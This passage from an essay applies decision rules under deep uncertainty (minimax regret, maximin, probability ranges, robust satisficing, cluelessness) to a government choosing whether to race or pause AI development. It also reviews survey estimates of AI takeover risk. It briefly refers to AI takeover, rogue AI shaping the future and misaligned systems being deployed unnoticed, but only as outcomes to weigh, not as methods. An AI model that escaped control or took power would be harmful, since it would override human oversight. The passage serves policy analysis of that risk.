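The match with even odds can also fail when the list has three policies. As the discussion of policy lists showed, adding Dismantle (worth 10 in the easy world and 90 in the hard one) makes minimax regret switch from Race to Pause. The expected values of the three are

$$EV(\text{Race}) = 100 - 100p, \quad EV(\text{Pause}) = 20 + 30p, \quad EV(\text{Dismantle}) = 10 + 80p.$$

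Pause has a higher expected value than Race only if $p$, the probability of the hard world, is above 0.62, and a higher expected value than Dismantle only if $p$ is below 0.2. No probability meets both conditions, so Pause never has the highest expected value. At even odds, Race and Dismantle are each worth 50 and Pause is worth 35, yet minimax regret recommends Pause.

The problem is plainer with a lottery in which the government races with probability one quarter and dismantles with probability three quarters. Its expected value is 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 10 = 32.5 in the easy world, against 20 for Pause, and 0.75 × 90 = 67.5 in the hard world, against 50. The lottery is better than Pause in both worlds, so this criticism does not depend on how likely the hard world is.

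A defender can again object to valuing a lottery by its average. That position is coherent, but deep uncertainty does not support it, because the odds of the draw are known exactly. If the government accepts averages and adds lotteries to its list, minimax regret no longer recommends Pause. It recommends an even chance of Race and Dismantle, whose expected regret is 45 in either world. That lottery is among the best choices at $p = 0.5$. In any finite table with lotteries on the list, the lottery that minimises the largest expected regret is a best choice at some probability, which follows from a theorem von Neumann proved in 1928.

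### Whether drawing up the list already uses probabilities

A government has to choose its list of worlds before it can use either rule, and some critics think this choice relies on probabilities. For example, the list leaves out a world in which a pause drives the best researchers to a small country that then conquers everyone. The natural reason for leaving it out is that it is too unlikely to matter, which is a judgement of probability even without a number. Such judgements can change what a rule recommends. As shown earlier, removing the easy world in which the rival always races switched minimax regret from racing to pausing.

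The same applies to the entry in each cell. A government that enters 20, the value of the typical version of rival dominance, ignores the chance of the worst version, and one that enters −40 treats the worst version as certain. A government that gave the worst version a one-in-three chance and the typical version a two-in-three chance would enter 0, and Race and Pause would tie under maximin.

Defenders of the rules argue that deciding a world is possible takes far less knowledge than saying how likely it is. Someone who puts the hard world at 5% and someone who puts it at 60% can agree that it belongs on the list. Defenders add that some worlds can be excluded without knowing any likelihoods, just as a person who knows that an urn holds only blue and green balls can rule out drawing a yellow one without knowing the proportions. They also argue that including the worst version need not express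 a belief about how likely it is, since people wear seat belts without expecting to crash.

The seat-belt reply is sound within limits, but it presupposes a worst case, and what counts as the worst depends partly on how hard someone has looked. *From Cluelessness to Clarity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends comparing worst cases but concedes that they are only the worst anyone has imagined. It recommends asking what would happen if each hidden assumption failed. A government that spends much more time asking this about takeover than about rival dominance will probably find a worse outcome for takeover.

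The critics seem right that excluding far-fetched worlds requires judging their probability, but wrong that excluding impossible ones does. Excluding a world as far-fetched means putting its probability below some line, and including it means putting its probability above that line. Dominitz and Manski's degrees of membership make the line gradual without turning it into a probability. But a government that can say that both $p$ and the chance of the easy world are above a line already knows that $p$ lies in a range, and it would be wasteful to ignore that.

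### Ranges of probability

If the government cannot settle on one value of $p$ but can rule out some values, it can calculate the expected value of each option across the remaining range.

| Range of $p$ | Race is worth | Pause is worth | Better throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 70 falling to 40 | 29 rising to 38 | Race |
| 0.65 to 0.9 | 35 falling to 10 | 39.5 rising to 47 | Pause |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 50 falling to 30 | 35 rising to 41 | Neither |

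In the top two rows, the government needs neither a more exact estimate nor a worst-case rule. The choice is hard only when the range includes the break-even value.

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule for that case in 1989. The government finds each option's lowest expected value across the range and chooses the option whose lowest value is highest. For the range from 0.5 to 0.7, the lowest expected value is 30 for Race (at 0.7) and 35 for Pause (at 0.5), so the rule recommends pausing.

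Minimax regret compares each option with the better one at each probability. At 0.5, Pause falls short of Race by 15, and at 0.7, Race falls short of Pause by 11. Race has the smaller maximum shortfall, so minimax regret recommends racing. Maximin and minimax regret therefore still disagree when the government knows quite a lot about $p$.

The regret version has a simple general form. If the range runs from $a$ to $b$ and includes the break-even value, Pause's largest shortfall is $80 - 130a$ and Race's is $130b - 80$. Pause has the smaller one when

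$$\frac{a+b}{2} > \frac{80}{130}.$$

A government that minimizes its maximum regret over a range of values for $p$ acts as if $p$ were the midpoint of that range. Under total ignorance, the range is 0 to 1 and the midpoint is one half, which gives the even-odds result again. For the range from 0.5 to 0.7, the midpoint is 0.6, just below 0.62.

On the range from 0 to 1, Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule is ordinary maximin, because the lowest expected value of each option is then its worst result. The rule is less extreme on narrower ranges, but its recommendation can still depend on small changes to the endpoints, and those endpoints may not be much easier to defend than a single probability. If the range is 0.45 to 0.66 instead of 0.5 to 0.7, the lowest expected value is 34 for Race and 33.5 for Pause, so the rule recommends racing.

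The philosophers Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad raise a related objection in *Tough enough?* (2022). They compare a set of probabilities to a committee whose members each hold one view, and object that Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule lets the most extreme members decide. The objection has less force for a table with only two worlds, because expected values there change linearly with the probability, so the value at 0.6 is the average of the values at 0.5 and 0.7. It matters more when there are intermediate worlds in which one policy does much better than another.

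They also discuss more permissive rules. Under Liberal, an option is acceptable if it is best at some probability in the set. Under Maximal, it is acceptable unless a single other option beats it at every probability in the set. For Race and Pause on the range from 0.5 to 0.7, both rules accept both options. When Dismantle is added and the range is 0.1 to 0.7, Liberal rejects Pause because it isn't best at any probability in the range. Maximal accepts Pause because Dismantle does worse than Pause at 0.1 and Race does worse than Pause at 0.7. A strict rule called Conservative accepts only an option that is best at every probability in the set, and on this range it accepts nothing.

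### Published estimates of catastrophe

If published estimates all fell on one side of the break-even value, a government could act on them without agreeing on an exact figure. The largest survey comes from the research group AI Impacts, which has polled AI researchers four times since 2016, according to its *FAQ*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the latest round, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses for people who had published in six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and after removing people invited by mistake, the organisers analysed 1,580 answers.

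The survey question was how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. When the organisers pooled three wordings of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, reports that a quarter of answers were at 1% or below and that the top quarter extended to 100%. He concludes that the field cannot agree on anything, which leaves an outsider with little guidance.

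There are three reasons not to rely heavily on these figures. The organisers think the sample has too few researchers from the leading companies, which publish less than they used to. The answers also predate the AI agents' attacks of 2026. Finally, the answers depend heavily on the wording of the questions. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked about automating every occupation, they gave a 50% chance by 2098.

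Other estimates are about different events, and people reached them in different ways:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of modern AI, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not unreasonable. He also said "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.
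- That month a safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI could kill everyone within ten years at more than 10%, as the headline of Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* has it.
- More than 270 experts consulted by the MIT AI Risk Initiative gave a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if there are no further safeguards, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*. Catastrophic here means more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which is far short of takeover.
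- In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential risk estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause. The median was 25%, the answers ran from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

Most of the summit's guests had chosen to work on these dangers, so one would expect them to give high numbers. Some prominent figures give no number at all. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano spoke in September of "meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly in the very near term. According to Insider.gr's *Θα πεθάνουμε όλοι από την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη;*, the Forecasting Research Institute asks experts and experienced forecasters for numerical predictions and later checks their accuracy. Accurate predictions on ordinary questions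 would be some evidence of skill, but nobody can build a track record of predicting human extinction.

Taken at face value, the middle half of the AI Impacts answers, from 1% to 25%, lies below the example's break-even value of 62%. A government that used this range for $p$ would race, whichever rule it followed. Only the highest answers in the survey, and those of a minority at the summit, exceed 62%. If takeover is worth −1,000, however, the break-even value is 7%, which is within the 1% to 25% range.

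This comparison wrongly treats the chance of a catastrophe as the chance of a hard world. Even in a hard world, takeover happens only if someone builds very capable AI without first finding better methods. A researcher who thinks the world is probably hard may still give a low chance of catastrophe if they expect governments to step in after a serious accident. A commenter on Hanania's essay noted that some optimistic forecasts probably already assume that governments will restrict the technology. $p$ is therefore the forecast chance of takeover divided by the share of hard worlds in which the forecaster expects takeover.

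| Forecast of takeover | Every hard world ends in takeover | Half of them do | Three in ten do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $p$ = 1% | $p$ = 2% | $p$ = 3% |
| 10% | $p$ = 10% | $p$ = 20% | $p$ = 33% |
| 25% | $p$ = 25% | $p$ = 50% | $p$ = 83% |

A median researcher would reach the break-even value of 62% only if fewer than about one in six hard worlds ended in takeover. The table also assumes that no easy world ends in takeover. Some respondents may have counted a permanent human dictatorship as a severe loss of human power, and their figure for $p$ would be lower.

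The decision depends on the chance of takeover if the leader races, and almost no survey asks for it. The AI Futures Project gives an illustrative figure of this kind, 75% for a full-speed race, which is above the break-even value.

Even so, more than half of the researchers questioned in one survey wanted to slow or stop frontier development, according to Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. With a median forecast of 10%, that position is consistent with maximising expected value if researchers think takeover is many times worse than a lost lead, or if they have in mind a mild or joint slowdown with a low break-even value.

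### Whether deep uncertainty exists

Knight argued in 1921 that people use "risk" for both situations where they can measure the chances, as with dice, and situations where they cannot, which he called uncertainty. In 1937 the economist John Maynard Keynes gave examples of uncertainty, including the prospect of a European war and the price of copper in twenty years, and wrote of them, "We simply do not know."

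The main argument against doing without probabilities is in Savage's 1954 book. He showed that anyone whose choices satisfy certain consistency conditions acts as if they had a probability for every event. The economist Milton Friedman accepted this and rejected Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty, holding that we may treat people as if they gave every conceivable event a numerical probability.

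A government's choices in the example can reveal its probability. If it weighs expected value and races in the original table, its $p$ must be below 62%. If it would pause were winning worth only 60, its $p$ must be above 44%. With enough such choices, an observer could estimate $p$ closely, even if the government insisted that it had no such probability.

People do not always choose this way. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns, one with equal numbers of red and black balls and one with an unknown mixture. Many people prefer to bet on the known urn, whichever colour wins. No probabilities fit this preference, because red and black would each need a probability below one half in the unknown urn, and the two must add up to one.

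A follower of Savage can say that such people are making a mistake, and an example using maximin shows the harm it can do. Suppose the government can also pay for emergency shelters, which lower the outcome by 1 point in the easy world and raise it by 60 in the hard world under either policy. If the government applies maximin to each decision separately, it pauses, because the worst case is 20 for Pause and 0 for Race. It also refuses the shelters, because their worst-case effect is −1, compared with 0 for refusing them.

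| | Easy world | Hard world |
|---|---|---|
| Pause without shelters | 20 | 50 |
| Race with shelters | 99 | 60 |

Racing and paying for the shelters would have been better in both worlds. The government paused as if the hard world were likely and refused the shelters as if that world were almost impossible. A defender of maximin can reply that the government should have put all four combinations in one table, where maximin recommends racing with shelters. That works, but no government can put every decision that depends on the difficulty of controlling AI into one table. Minimax regret avoids the problem in this case, because it recommends racing and paying for the shelters even when applied to each decision separately.

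Knight's side answers the claim that choices reveal probabilities by arguing that a number can exist without the evidence supporting it. Elster pointed out that one could get a political scientist to state a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would think of acting on it. Sunstein makes the same point with his two dogs, whose reactions to cars and strangers also imply probabilities. Hinton's remarks to the BBC fit both accounts. He gave 10% when asked, as Friedman would expect, and said that nobody knows how to estimate it, as Knight would expect.

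Few people who take deep uncertainty seriously think that governments know nothing about the chances. Sunstein believes that total ignorance is rare and that regulators can usually put some bounds on a probability. Ranges are therefore an attractive way to describe what a government knows, but they do not settle how it should choose. BSPS's *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability* argues that an approach that represents vague evidence more faithfully does not necessarily lead to better decisions. Philosopher John Broome, writing about climate change, recommends making a best estimate and maximising expected value even so. Mogensen and Thorstad describe the usual worry about his advice, that the policy that looks best on the estimate may be disastrous on other probabilities the evidence allows. For instance, racing wins by 2 points with an estimate of $p = 0.6$, but loses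 by 37 if 0.9 is the better figure.

### Whether the options can be compared at all

Some philosophers draw a more radical conclusion from vague evidence. In a series of essays that began in 2025, Anthony DiGiovanni argues that people who want to improve the world impartially, counting everyone affected no matter how distant, have no good reason to prefer one policy to another. He starts from a rule like Maximal, under which one policy is better than another only if it has the higher expected value at every probability the evidence allows. If each policy does better at some of those probabilities, the two are incomparable.

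Incomparable options are different from tied ones. If Race and Pause were tied, one extra point for Pause would make it the better option. But when $p$ ranges from 0.5 to 0.7, adding a point to both of Pause's results gives it 36 at $p = 0.5$, still below Race's 50, so the options remain incomparable.

*Cluelessness*, a summary of the argument, starts from the premises that precise expected values misrepresent what people know and that nobody has to fall back on a best guess. Its remaining premise is the empirical claim that people understand the possible consequences of their actions so coarsely, and have failed to imagine so many of them, that the ranges of expected value overlap for any two actions. DiGiovanni illustrates this with work on AI control, which means preventing untrustworthy AI from doing harm. In one calculation, the work lowers the chance that rogue AI shapes the long-term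 future by 2 percentage points and raises the chance that benevolent humans do by 1 point. The net effect is 0.0058 if a future shaped by those humans is worth 2 on his scale, but −0.0122 if it is worth 0.2 and nothing else changes. He thinks 2 and 0.2 are both defensible and any choice between them is arbitrary.

The argument concerns decisions based on impartial concern for the whole future. DiGiovanni accepts that people can make justified decisions about local aims in familiar circumstances without foreseeing every outcome. A government choosing between Race and Pause falls between these two cases. Its special duties to its own citizens and its focus on the next few decades narrow the consequences it must weigh, but powerful AI is unfamiliar.

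*From Cluelessness to Clarity* replies that requiring an option to win at every probability is a choice, and that comparing worst cases gives an answer more often. Yet the essay finds a tie when it applies this rule to a pause. If development continues, people may deploy a misaligned system before anyone notices the fault. If responsible developers pause, reckless ones carry on and may do the same, and the work that piled up during the pause then comes out all at once. The essay suggests asking how far practical measures could improve each worst case, such as testing and staged release without a pause, or agreements and safety rules during one. This is sensible, but it adds better policies to the comparison without breaking the tie between the original two.

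Mogensen and Thorstad examine a less drastic response called robust satisficing, which analysts who use RAND's robust decision making often recommend. It means choosing the policy that does well enough across the widest range of possibilities. They explain its appeal by treating each probability as a voter. An older rule, the domain criterion, lets each voter choose a single favourite, as in most elections, whereas robust satisficing lets each voter approve every option that is good enough.

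The staged slowdown, worth 70 in the easy world and 40 in the hard one, shows the difference. Suppose the voters are all values of $p$ from 0 to 1, and an expected value of at least 40 is good enough.

| | Share of voters with it as favourite | Share of voters who approve it |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 43% | 60% |
| Staged slowdown | 40% | 100% |
| Pause | 17% | 33% |

Race wins the first vote only because the slowdown and Pause divide the more cautious voters, who are a majority. Vote-splitting matters much less with approval voting, and the slowdown wins easily. Mogensen and Thorstad use a similar case, in which two versions of a climate policy split their supporters. When Race and Pause are the only options, the result depends on the standard for what counts as good enough. Race wins if the standard is between about 29 and 50, and Pause wins if it is lower. The method includes no rule for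 setting the standard.

Calculating the share of voters who approve an option requires measuring how much of the range each group takes up, and this measure seems to be a probability. Mogensen and Thorstad explain Savage's objection to such second-order probabilities. If every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely to be correct, averaging them gives the hard world a probability of exactly one half, and the government should use that probability.

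Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a solution, though they are not sure it will persuade people. Perhaps no single probability is correct, because the evidence is too thin to support one. The size of a set of probabilities would then not measure the chance that it contains the correct one. They admit that this fits badly with how analysts usually talk, since calling a probability "unknown" suggests that there is one to know.

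The defence is weaker still when a government counts the worlds in which each option is good enough, which is the more common use of robust satisficing. With a standard of 30, Race is good enough only in the easy world, Pause only in the hard one, and the slowdown in both. Counting these as one, one and two gives the two worlds equal weight. Since only one of them is real, the government is again treating the hard world as having a probability of one half.
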